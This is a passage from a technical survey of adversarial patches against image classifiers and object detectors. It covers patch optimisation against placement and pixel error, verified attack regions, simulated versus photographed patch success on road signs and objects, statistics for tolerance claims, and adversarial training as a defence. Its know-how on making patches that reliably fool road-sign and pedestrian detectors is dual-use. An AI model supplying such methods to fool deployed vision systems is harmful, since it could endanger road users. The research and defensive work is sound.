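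The estimate also explains why this search favours flat regions. Maximising J(p) − ρ ||g|| means looking for a high value with a gentle slope, and PGN penalises the slope for the same reason. P-SAM adds e\* to the patch, computes a new gradient there, moves the original patch along that gradient, and clips the colours to between 0 and 1, without computing the expression itself. Each outer step needs two gradients, compared with seven or nine for RAP.

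### Where the single step fails

The estimate is exact if J really is a straight slope. To see what curvature does to it, take a patch with only two adjustable values, u and v, and let

J(u, v) = 10 − u² − 16v²

This is a ridge, gentle along u and steep on both sides along v. Let ρ = 0.5.

| Patch at (u, v) | Error from the single step | J there | True worst error | J there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
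| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.03, 0.50) | 4.24 | (0.01, 0.50) | 4.23 |
| (1, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 7.75 | (0.07, ±0.50) | 4.93 |
| (0, 0) | none, the gradient is zero | 10 | (0, ±0.50) | 6 |

At (0.1, 0.1) the gradient points almost straight across the ridge, and the single step finds nearly the true worst case. At (1, 0) the gradient runs along the ridge, so the step follows the gentle slope and misses the steep drop to either side. The true worst error is almost perpendicular to the one it finds. At the top of the ridge the formula divides by zero. Programs usually prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the computed error zero.

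The single step also fails near (1, 0), where the gradient along v is small but not zero. At (1, 0.01) it gives 7.64, against a true worst case of 4.77. Sign steps work much better there, because they move every value by the same amount however small its gradient. Exactly at (1, 0), though, an inner loop that starts from zero error, as RAP's does, would stay on the ridge no matter how many steps it took. A random start would move it off the ridge.

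The outer step is affected too. At (1, 0) the second gradient is (−3, 0), which moves the patch towards the top of the ridge but contains no information about how narrow the ridge is. If a slightly lower but much broader hill lay nearby, this gradient would not direct the optimiser towards it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in transfer attacks. Attacks that look for flat regions still end up in "flat-yet-sharp" areas, which the paper calls deceptive flatness.

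It isn't known how often real patches sit on such ridges. A long optimisation makes them more likely because it continues until the slope is small, and how far J falls then depends mainly on the curvature. Comparing the result of the single step with that of a longer inner search from several random starts would show how much the training objective overstated a finished patch's tolerance.

### Why tolerance to pixel errors does not cover shifts

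Moving a patch by one pixel also changes its pixel values, but whether a patch that tolerates pixel noise also tolerates small shifts depends on its pattern. The table compares two 50 by 50 patches with values between 0.3 and 0.9, each moved one pixel sideways. The comparison covers only the 49 columns where the old and new positions overlap.

| Pattern | Change in each value | Length of the whole change |
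|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Even ramp from 0.3 on the left to 0.9 on the right | 0.012 | 1.0 |

For the striped patch, the shift changes every value by almost ten times RAP's largest limit of 16/255, so tolerance to pixel errors within that limit doesn't show that the patch tolerates the shift. Changes to the ramp stay within the limit even after a shift of 5 pixels, except in the edge columns where the patch covers or uncovers the background.

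Rotation has a similar effect. Turning the striped patch by 5 degrees moves its top and bottom rows about 2 pixels sideways in opposite directions and leaves the middle row almost in place. Some bands of the patch keep their stripes, others have them reversed, and interpolation blurs the bands in between towards grey.

Raising the pixel limit until it includes the shift doesn't work either. A limit of 0.6 for each value would cover the shifted stripes, but it would also cover a uniform grey of 0.6, which differs from the stripes by only 0.3. That grey erases the stripes, and no striped pattern can work as an attack without them. The inner search has to try one-pixel shifts directly. They add only a handful of patterns, far fewer than a limit of 0.6 would allow.

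A shift can change the pixels a lot and do little harm, because a classifier may respond to a pattern in much the same way when it lies one pixel further along. A two-pixel shift returns the stripes to the same values everywhere except at the edges. The size of the pixel change is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a shift does, whether that change is large or small.

Small opacity errors, by contrast, fit within a limit on the error in each pixel value. A patch that survived every pixel error of up to 16/255 would also survive an opacity error of 0.06. Training with the single step does not guarantee this, because the step may miss the worst error.

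P-SAM also averages over viewpoints and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and both could help against shifts. The penalty is about 50 times as large for the stripes as for the ramp, so it pushes the optimiser towards smooth patterns. If a P-SAM patch tolerates misplacement, these two parts are more likely to be the cause than the pixel noise. Showing otherwise would require comparing patches made with and without the noise.

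A design that covered both kinds of error in the worst case would solve

maximise over p: minimum over shifts, rotations and pixel errors e of J(p + e, misplaced patch)

A low-compute version could run the model at each of the 16 corners of the jitter set, keep the worst, and take the single pixel step there. Each outer step would need 16 model runs and two gradients, fewer gradients than averaging over 8 random views. This version could miss a bad placement between the corners or a bad pixel error across a ridge in the loss. No published work appears to have tested it.

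## Attack regions with a proof

If the inner search misses the worst jitter, the patch looks more tolerant than it is. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Li, Kazi and colleagues (*E-Globe*, 2026) replaced projected gradients with an exact optimisation method and found markedly more harmful pixel errors.

A neural network verifier calculates a lower bound on the attack objective over a given set of inputs, so it may understate an attack's tolerance but cannot overstate it. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used verifiers to turn single attack images into regions in which every image fools the classifier.

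### The region

A provably robust adversarial example is a large connected region of inputs, all made by altering one image, with a proof that the network assigns the same wrong class to every one of them. For pixel changes, the region is a box that gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. For geometric changes, the box gives a range for each transformation parameter, such as a rotation between 4 and 10 degrees and an enlargement between 3% and 9%.

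Dimitrov and colleagues look for the largest jitter set within which the attack always succeeds, whereas the max-min problem fixes the set in advance. A designer can then aim for the centre of the box. In the example, the centre is a rotation of 7 degrees and an enlargement of 6%, which tolerates simultaneous errors of up to 3 degrees and 3 percentage points.

### Bounding a small network by hand

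Suppose u is a shift and v an angle, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. Let M be the margin, the score of the intended wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so the attack succeeds when M is positive. Take a tiny network with

M = 2.5 − ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u − v)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lowest value of M is 0.5, which occurs at u = 1 whatever the angle, so the attack succeeds throughout the jitter set. A verifier has to establish this without trying every point.

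The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes each quantity's range from the ranges of its inputs. Both u + v and u − v lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and M is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The proof fails because the intervals allow both ReLUs to equal 2 at once, which would require v to be both 1 and −1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same two sums, which add up to 2u. Their total lies between −2 and 2, but interval bound propagation gives −4 to 4.

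The verifier can tighten the bound by dividing the range of angles into k equal parts and treating each part separately. The bound then becomes 0.5 − 2/k. With five parts it is 0.1, which proves that the attack always succeeds.

Another remedy is to keep the bounds as functions of u and v. For inputs between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 1. Substituting this line for both ReLUs gives

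M ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(u + v) + 1] − [0.5(u − v) + 1] = 0.5 − u

The angle cancels out, and the bound improves from −1.5 to −0.5. Dimitrov and colleagues use a verifier of this type, DeepPoly, which carries such substitutions back through every layer to the input. This gives a linear function L that is never above M. The minimum of L over a box is easy to find, because each variable with a positive coefficient takes its lower limit and each with a negative coefficient its upper limit. With more than two classes, the verifier computes one such function for each class that the wrong class must outscore.

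### Shrinking the candidate until the proof succeeds

Their method, PARADE, starts with a candidate box that is probably too large and then trims it:

1. Run ordinary attacks many times and fit a box around the successful ones.
2. Run the verifier on the box to get L and its lowest value e. If e is not negative, stop and return the box.
3. Otherwise, find the largest box inside the current one on which L is at least −p, where p = c × (−e) and c is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is below a small threshold, use p = 0.
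4. Return to step 2 with the smaller box.

Here is the procedure on the tiny network, with c = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.01. Only the upper limit of u has to move, because v has no effect on L.

| Range of u | Lowest value of L | p | New upper limit of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| −1 to 0.750 | −0.067 | 0.033 | 0.714 |
| −1 to 0.714 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.708 |
| −1 to 0.708 | +0.005 | | proof succeeds |

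Trimming gradually helps because the verifier computes a new L in each round, and the bounds get tighter as the box shrinks. Using p = 0 from the start would cut u at 0.5 and keep 75% of the original box, while the gradual version keeps 85%. The attack works in the whole box, so the other 15% is lost only because the bounds are loose.

In real networks, PARADE's measure of box size depends on the number of unknowns. For pixel changes it maximises the sum of the widths, a linear programme that may fix a few pixels at one value and leave the others wide ranges. For three or four geometric parameters it maximises the logarithm of the volume, which favours ranges of similar width. It does this with projected gradients from 50 to 500 starting points. A poor gradient search makes the region smaller but cannot invalidate the result, because PARADE returns a box only if it passes the verifier.

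Dimitrov and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks by at least the factor c in every round if the verifier's bounds never get worse on a smaller box. Most verifiers, including DeepPoly, do not guarantee this condition, although it usually holds in practice. In one experiment, raising c from 0.45 to 0.65 increased the number of proven regions from 25 to 42 out of 46 and the average run time from 264 to 441 seconds. At 0.85, the method proved 44 regions with an average run time of 871 seconds.

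### Results for pixel changes

They tested the method on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each candidate region in the table corresponds to one image and one wrong class that ordinary attacks could reach. The comparison method, uniform shrinking, moves every limit of the box inwards by the same amount. A region counts as proven only if it contains more than 1,000 different images.

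| Network | Neurons | Candidates | Proven, uniform | Proven, PARADE | Median images, uniform | Median images, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10^24 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10^339 | 10^494 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10^9 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10^360 | 10^486 |
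| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10^380 | 10^573 |

Computing a region on the largest network took about 2 minutes. On two of the MNIST networks, the fully connected one and the large convolutional one, PARADE's first bounds were so loose, with shortfalls above 1,000, that the trimming did not converge until uniform shrinking had reduced the shortfalls to below 100.

The regions are narrow despite the large counts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacks could change each by at most 0.008, which allows about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. If the counts refer to those levels, the full range contains about 10^2147 images, and a region of 10^573 images corresponds to an average of about 1.5 levels per colour value. The regions therefore tolerate much smaller pixel errors than the 16/255 used by Qin and colleagues.

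The regions were still useful for attacking randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. Dimitrov and colleagues measured how far one could move from an attack image with the defended classifier still guaranteed to give the wrong class. This distance was on average two to six times as large for images at the centres of PARADE's regions as for single attacks. The comparison somewhat favours PARADE, because they tested every method at the noise level that suited PARADE best.

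### Results for geometric changes

In the geometric experiments, the transformation alone makes the network err, with no added pattern. A companion program, DeepG, first encloses all the images that a range of transformations can produce, and DeepPoly then bounds the network's output on that enclosure. The comparison method takes a similar amount of time and splits the candidate box into more pieces without trimming it. Six of the nine combinations are shown here.

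| Network | Largest changes in the search | Candidates | Proven, splitting only | Proven, PARADE | Average time, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | rotation 17°, scaling 18%, shear | 54 | 10 | 51 | 13 min |
| MNIST, small | scaling 20%, shifts of 1.7 pixels | 56 | 5 | 51 | 9 min |
| MNIST, large | rotation 10°, scaling 15%, shear | 50 | 9 | 44 | 14 min |
| CIFAR-10, small | rotation 2.5°, scaling 10%, shear | 29 | 1 | 29 | 23 min |
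| CIFAR-10, small | scaling 10%, shifts of 1 pixel right and up | 32 | 1 | 32 | 16 min |
| CIFAR-10, small | rotation 8°, scaling 5%, contrast, brightness | 25 | 1 | 21 | 25 min |

Across all nine combinations, PARADE proved 356 of 392 candidates and splitting alone proved 33. The networks were trained to be provably robust, so proofs may be harder to obtain for ordinary networks.

The headline figure of 10^599 images comes from rotation, scaling and shear on the small CIFAR-10 network. It counts images inside DeepG's enclosure, including many that no rotation, scaling or shear could produce. A designer would want to know how many degrees of rotation a region tolerates, which the figure does not show.

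### Regions that only look robust

Dimitrov and colleagues also built regions with expectation over transformation, on the large MNIST network with rotation, scaling and shear. They looked for the largest box in which at least 90% of sampled transformations fooled the network. They found 24 regions this way, compared with 44 that had a proof, and on average 95.5% of the samples in the 24 regions fooled the network.

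They then sampled from a small box in each region, at the corner closest to the unaltered image. Each side of the box was a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of these samples fooled the network, and in nine of them none did.

With three parameters, such a corner fills only 0.1% of the region. Even if every attack in it fails, the region's average success drops by at most 0.1 percentage points, and 1,000 random samples miss the corner entirely about 37% of the time. Failures are most likely in this corner because attacks there alter the image least, so attacks in the other corners may well succeed more often. But a designer who treated the edges of such a region as the patch's tolerance would be wrong in more than half of these cases.

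### Applying the method to patches and opacity

None of these regions covers a patch moving against a fixed scene or a change in the patch's opacity. Changes in brightness and contrast come closest to opacity errors, but they affect the whole image. Each proof also covers a single original image, whereas a patch usually has to work on many backgrounds.

Opacity should be the easiest error to add, because the blended image is linear in the opacity and a linear verifier can represent the possible images exactly with one unknown. Whole-pixel shifts don't need a verifier, because a tester can run the model on all 49 placements within 3 pixels. To cover both errors, the tester could use the verifier to seek a proof over the range of opacities at each placement.

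Rotations and fractional shifts are harder. On the patch with one-pixel stripes described earlier, a shift of between 0 and 1 pixel can give each pixel any value from 0.3 to 0.9. A separate interval for each pixel would therefore include the uniform grey that erases the stripes, and the verifier could not prove anything without splitting the shifts into small steps. Yang and colleagues handle geometric changes with intervals and many such splits. Their verifier, built to protect models, ran 60 to 42,600 times faster than an earlier one. But its bounds are constants that do not depend on the angle or shift, so it could check a finished region but could not be used to decide which side PARADE should trim.

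### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Dimitrov and colleagues name network size as the main obstacle, since the verifiers they relied on did not scale to ImageNet classifiers. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier that always gives an exact answer may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods leave some cases undecided. Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds, the final bounds hardly changed for a two-layer network, but they changed by 2.5 to 5.6 for four-layer networks and by more than 750 for a six-layer network.

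*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools in this annual contest now compute linear bounds on graphics processors and split undecided ReLUs into their "on" and "off" cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. Most of the questions concern whether a network behaves correctly, but these tools can also prove that an attack always works if the tester swaps the correct class for the wrong one in the question.

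The test problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the allowed pixel error is 1/255. One problem set uses VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a question is.

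The camera-movement problems show more clearly how far these proofs are from covering practical jitter. The task is to determine whether a classifier of indoor objects stays correct when the camera turns by around 0.00025 degrees or moves by 0.00001 metres. Covering rotations of up to 5 degrees either way with intervals of that size would take 20,000 separate proofs, before adding shifts or opacity. Turning a camera differs from tilting a patch, so the number is only a rough guide.

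Memory is another limit, because the calculation stores extra values for every neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's weights over two graphics processors and obtained a complete proof for one of the larger CIFAR-100 classifiers. Tighter bounds may also help. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that, on test networks chosen for the paper, its bounds without any splitting beat strong verifiers that do split.

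A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the 2025 competition, two tools that aim for rigorous proofs gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: NeuralSAT gave five and CORA gave two. Every problem in the SoundnessBench set has a hidden counterexample that projected gradients struggle to find, so any claimed proof there is probably the result of a bug.

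Rounding is another problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another, and the 2026 rules treat answers within 0.0001 of the boundary separately. The same could happen at the edge of an attack region, where the margin is close to zero. Requiring the margin to exceed a small positive number, instead of zero, would guard against this but make the region slightly smaller.

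## Whether simulated tolerance holds in front of a camera

An inner search and a proof both cover only the errors that a program can imitate. A camera adds others, such as uneven light, over-exposure and sensor noise. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the difference between simulated and printed patches with five objects and two older detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 when a program pasted the patch into the picture, and 0.90 when the camera photographed a printed copy. The printed patches therefore lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the simulated ones. Some of the variation comes from the camera alone. When the team photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, an average of 78% of the pixels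 differed from one picture to the next, counting even the smallest change.

### A coloured lamp and its digital imitation

Finding out which errors a simulation models wrongly requires varying them one at a time, both in simulation and in front of a camera. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) does this with a single indoor scene of household objects. Its main patch makes YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, miss objects anywhere in the picture.

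| Varied | In front of the camera | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the image plane | patch fails beyond about 20° | the same |
| Tilt away from the camera | patch works up to about 40° | the same |
| Size | larger patches work better | the same, with a stronger effect |
| Brightness | patch fails when the picture is over-exposed | no change |
| Hue of the light | patch fails between about 200° and 300° on the colour circle | slight changes between 150° and 200° |

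For geometric changes, the simulation predicted the limits of the patch's tolerance roughly correctly but overestimated its strength. For colour changes, it got the limits wrong too. Over-exposure explains part of the error for colour changes, because a camera cannot record values above 1. If the exposure doubles, patch values of 0.9 and 0.3 become 1 and 0.6. If it quadruples, both become 1 and the pattern disappears.

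The paper's headline discrepancy of up to 64% comes from the hue experiment. With the patch in the scene, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 in the best digital imitation of that light, a difference of about 64% of the first score. This compares two detector scores with the patch present, so it does not measure a loss of attack success, which would also require the detector's score without a patch. If that score were 0.90 in both settings, for example, the real patch would have lowered it by 0.50 and the simulated one by 0.76, so the simulation would have overstated the patch's effect by about half. The scene also contained so few objects that missing a single one changes the score noticeably.

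Schack and colleagues could match size and angle directly in simulation, but for the lamp they trained a small neural network to choose changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would turn a photograph in natural light into one under the lamp. They had 28 photographs and used 23 for training. They conclude that colour adjustments alone do not fully reproduce the lamp's effect. This is plausible, because the adjustments treat every pixel alike, while a real lamp lights near and far surfaces differently and each material reflects the light in its own way. With so little training data, though, some of the gap may be due to the network.

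They also tested smaller patches that each cover part of one object and hide it from YOLOv5. The table gives the detector's mean confidence in four objects when they tilted the patch away from the camera about one of the two possible axes. Lower confidence means a stronger attack.

| Tilt | Person | Cup | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| −60° | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
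| −30° | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0° | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 60° | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Schack and colleagues report that the attack works relatively well up to 30 degrees, which is true of the bottle but not of the racket. The tolerance also depends on direction. The cup disappeared completely at 30 degrees one way but kept a confidence of 0.43 at 30 degrees the other way, so a single figure such as "within 30 degrees" would mislead. The tested angles are too far apart to show the effect of a 5-degree tilt.

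### Road signs in their own pose and light

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, built from street photographs containing 14,651 real road signs. For each sign, it stores the numbers needed to draw a patch onto the sign as the camera would have seen it.

The first set of numbers describes the pose. A program finds four reference points on the sign's outline, compares them with the same points on a front view, and derives the perspective warp that connects the two. The second set describes the light. The program takes the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values as a brightness b, and the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles as a contrast c. A patch with colours p then appears as

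relit patch = c p + b

Suppose shade multiplies a sign's pixel values by c = 0.4 and adds b = 0.15. Patch values of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.51 and 0.27, so the pattern's contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.24. A patch with an opacity of 0.4 on an even background of 0.25 would give the same values. Dim light therefore weakens an opaque patch as translucency does, and a patch designed to tolerate opacity errors may also tolerate some changes in light.

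To check the method, the team photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch. The relit patches differed from the photographed ones by 0.11 per colour value (root mean square), nearly twice the 16/255 that Qin and colleagues allowed in their search for harmful pixel errors. A designer who allows only 16/255 for colour errors may therefore be underestimating them.

For comparison, Hingun and colleagues built a simpler test like those in earlier papers. It pastes one clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table shows attack success rates on three detectors without special defences, averaged over 11 groups of signs.

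| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium | simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Large | simple | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

For small patches, the simple test overstated success by 29 to 50 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two success rates across groups of signs, so the simple test's results didn't predict which signs were easiest to attack. A tester can't correct those results by subtracting a fixed amount. The patches in the simple test were designed on drawn signs and the others on real ones, so the two rates come from different patches as well as different tests.

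The paper concludes that existing patches fail on most images. That is true of the small patches in the table, but medium patches succeeded more than half the time on two of the three detectors, and large patches over 80% of the time on all three.

Of the modelling choices, lighting had the largest effect on the measured success rate. Leaving out the relighting step raised the rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, while replacing the perspective warp with a simpler one changed it much less. Adding random colour changes or noise while designing the patches made them little or no stronger. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs without these variations and between 15.4% and 16.1% with them. This may be because the photographs used in the design already had real lighting.

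REAP draws each patch at its intended place on the sign, so its success rates do not account for placement error. Its realism check compares pixels and corner positions, so it does not show that a detector would make the same mistakes on a drawn patch as on a real one.

### The same patch photographed and rendered

Yuan and Zhang made that comparison for AdvScene, their framework for testing patches in reconstructed scenes. A program uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn photographs taken around an object into a three-dimensional model of the scene, made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They design a patch for one photograph, the anchor view, by averaging over the rotations, shifts and size changes listed earlier. The program then attaches the patch to the object's surface in the model, reusing existing blobs to keep the patch on the surface and adding new ones to reproduce its fine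 detail. Finally, it renders the scene from other viewpoints.

To compare simulation with real photographs, researchers put printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. They estimated the camera's position for every photograph and rendered a model of the object from the same position. They also tested the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to fit the view and pastes it into the picture. The classifier was a vision transformer.

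| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
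| | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The pasted patch had its highest success rate in the setting where the real patch succeeded only once in about 530 photographs (0.19%). A pasted patch still looks much as it does from the front, but a real patch loses that appearance when seen from close by and far to the side. A tester who used pasted patches to find the worst viewing condition would have chosen the wrong one.

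This failure does not show in the overall rates because overestimates in some settings cancel underestimates in others. Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the gap between the overall simulated and photographed success rates, which gives 93.54% for pasting and 99.30% for AdvScene. When the gap is measured in each of the eight settings and then averaged, it is 19 points for pasting and 6 for AdvScene. Beyond 3 metres AdvScene overestimates success by about 15 to 17 points, so Yuan and Zhang rely mainly on its results at shorter distances.

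Once the camera moved, a patch designed by averaging over a narrow range of transformations did only slightly better than one designed without any. The narrow range covered rotations of up to 5 degrees, shifts of up to 3 pixels and size changes of up to 5%, close to the example jitter set used earlier. A patch designed with the strong transformations described earlier, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, did much better. But that version also averaged over eight samples per step instead of four, so the wider ranges may not account for all of the improvement.

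Yuan and Zhang then ran the test on 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. The patches succeeded mostly near the anchor view. In the driving scenes the working range was also lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side and the anchor view was not frontal. Patches designed for an object in one scene did hardly better than no patch when moved to the same kind of object in another.

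These tests move the camera and leave the patch fixed to the object, so they do not cover placement errors. The program also varied one quantity at a time, using 91 values for each of nine quantities and three noisy versions of each value. This gives 2,457 views per scene, but none that deliberately combine changes, such as a greater distance with a sideways view.

### Reporting a tolerance claim

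A tolerance claim should state the jitter set, including whether the patch moved relative to the object or the camera moved relative to both, and give the lowest success rate in the set as well as the mean. In outdoor tests, Tiliwalidi and colleagues reported 83.31% success over 2,624 images, but only 55.56% at 7 metres and 30 degrees. Bagley and colleagues complain that many papers show only isolated successes, from which readers can learn little about a patch's limits.

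The mean over a short stretch of views matters as well as the minimum, and is sometimes more relevant. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) points out that a vehicle will probably combine its predictions over several video frames before acting, so a patch that fails in one frame in ten could still cause harm.

The lowest rate is also harder to estimate than the mean, for example when a patch is tested in independent trials at 11 angles, from 5 degrees left to 5 degrees right in steps of 1 degree.

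| Trials per angle | Average lowest rate observed if the true rate is 90% at every angle | Chance that an angle with a true rate of 60% shows 80% or more | True rate is at least (95% confidence) if every trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 34% | 55% |
| 20 | 78% | 5% | 86% |
| 100 | 85% | under 0.1% | 97% |

With few trials, the lowest observed success rate can be too low or too high. Bad luck at one angle lowers it even when the patch works equally well at every angle, and good luck at a bad angle can hide the weakness. With five trials per angle, a third of testers would see a success rate of at least 80% at an angle where the patch works only 60% of the time.

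*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which is enough to reveal a large weakness but not a small one. A patch that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 86%. The bound in the last column is 0.05^(1/n) for n trials without a failure, so showing that a patch works at least 95% of the time would need 59 trials at each setting, all successful.

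When some trials fail, a tester can compute a 95% lower bound on the success rate at each setting and report the lowest. This is a valid 95% lower bound on the true minimum over the tested settings, with no correction needed for testing several of them. It does not cover the angles between them.

All of this holds only if the trials are independent. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so 300 frames from one clip may count as only a few independent trials. Photographs of the same object taken on the same day share the same lighting and any placement error.

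Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested patches meant to hide vehicles from aerial cameras. Their physical test detected no effect, but they reported an upper bound of 0.133 on the success rate instead of calling the attack a failure. That bound does not rule out the 0.121 they had measured in simulation. For n independent trials without a success, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 0.133 for 21 trials and first falls below 0.121 at 24 trials.

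They also compared every attack with a control of the same size. In one simulated test, their patch had a success rate of 0.127 and a plain grey square had 0.082, so most of the apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle. For a tolerance claim, the control should go through the same jitter as the patch, because a grey square tolerates small shifts very well.

A claim about a patch's tolerance should name the errors that the test left out. For example, testers might report that a patch succeeded in 97% of trials without jitter, in 91% on average over the 49 whole-pixel shifts within 3 pixels, and in 14 of 20 trials at the worst shift, and that they did not vary its angle, its opacity or the light. A reader can calculate from the 14 successes in 20 trials that the true success rate at that shift is at least 49%, with 95% confidence.

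## Training and certifying models against patches in any position

Someone who defends a model cannot count on the attacker misplacing the patch. In a digital image, an attacker can paste it exactly where it does the most harm, and with a sticker they can try several spots. The minimum over placement errors therefore becomes a maximum over placements when the aim is to test the model:

tolerant patch: maximise over p: minimum over δ in Δ of J(A(p, x, t₀ + δ))

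robustness test: maximise over p and t: J(A(p, x, t))

Here t ranges over every placement available to the attacker. The robustness test always gives at least as high a value, because the intended placement t₀ is among them. In the sliding example, with shifts of up to 2 pixels, the tolerant patch scored 6 and the best placement scored 10. If the attack needs a score of 8 to succeed, a tester who tried only tolerant patches would pass a model that a precisely placed patch can fool. A robustness test should therefore look for the best placement. A patch's tolerance is still worth reporting, because it indicates how easily someone could carry out the attack by hand.

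A search that misses the most harmful placement makes a model seem more robust than it is, just as an incomplete inner search makes a patch seem more tolerant than it is, so both errors favour whoever is making the claim.

### Training with optimised locations

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images that a program generates along the way, as Mądry and colleagues did with small pixel changes. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, applied it to patches and let the attack choose the position:

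minimise over w: average over images of [ maximum over p and t of L(w, A(p, x, t), y) + L(w, x, y) ]

The last term is the loss on the unaltered image. In practice, half of each training batch consists of unaltered images and half of attacked ones.

The images are 32 by 32 pixels and the patch is 8 by 8, or 6.25% of the image. The attack starts from a random position. In each iteration, it takes a sign step on the patch's colours and clips them to between 0 and 1. It then tries moving the patch 2 pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, or none if all four lower it. These trials take four extra model runs per iteration. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction.

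Training used 25 iterations per attack, but the test attacks were much stronger. Rao and colleagues ran 30 attempts of 100 iterations and 3 attempts of 1,000 on each image, and counted an error if any of the 33 succeeded. The test attack optimised the patch's location in all four directions. The table shows error rates for small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic-sign photographs.

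| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, no attack | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random pixels | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial patch in one fixed place | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial patch in random places | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Location optimised, one direction | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
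| Location optimised, four directions | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training with optimised locations greatly reduced the error under attack and left the error on unaltered images about the same, whereas adversarial training against small pixel changes usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The row for one fixed place shows that a defence can generalise badly to other positions. On GTSRB, that model had an error of only 3.0% when the test patch sat in the same place as in training.

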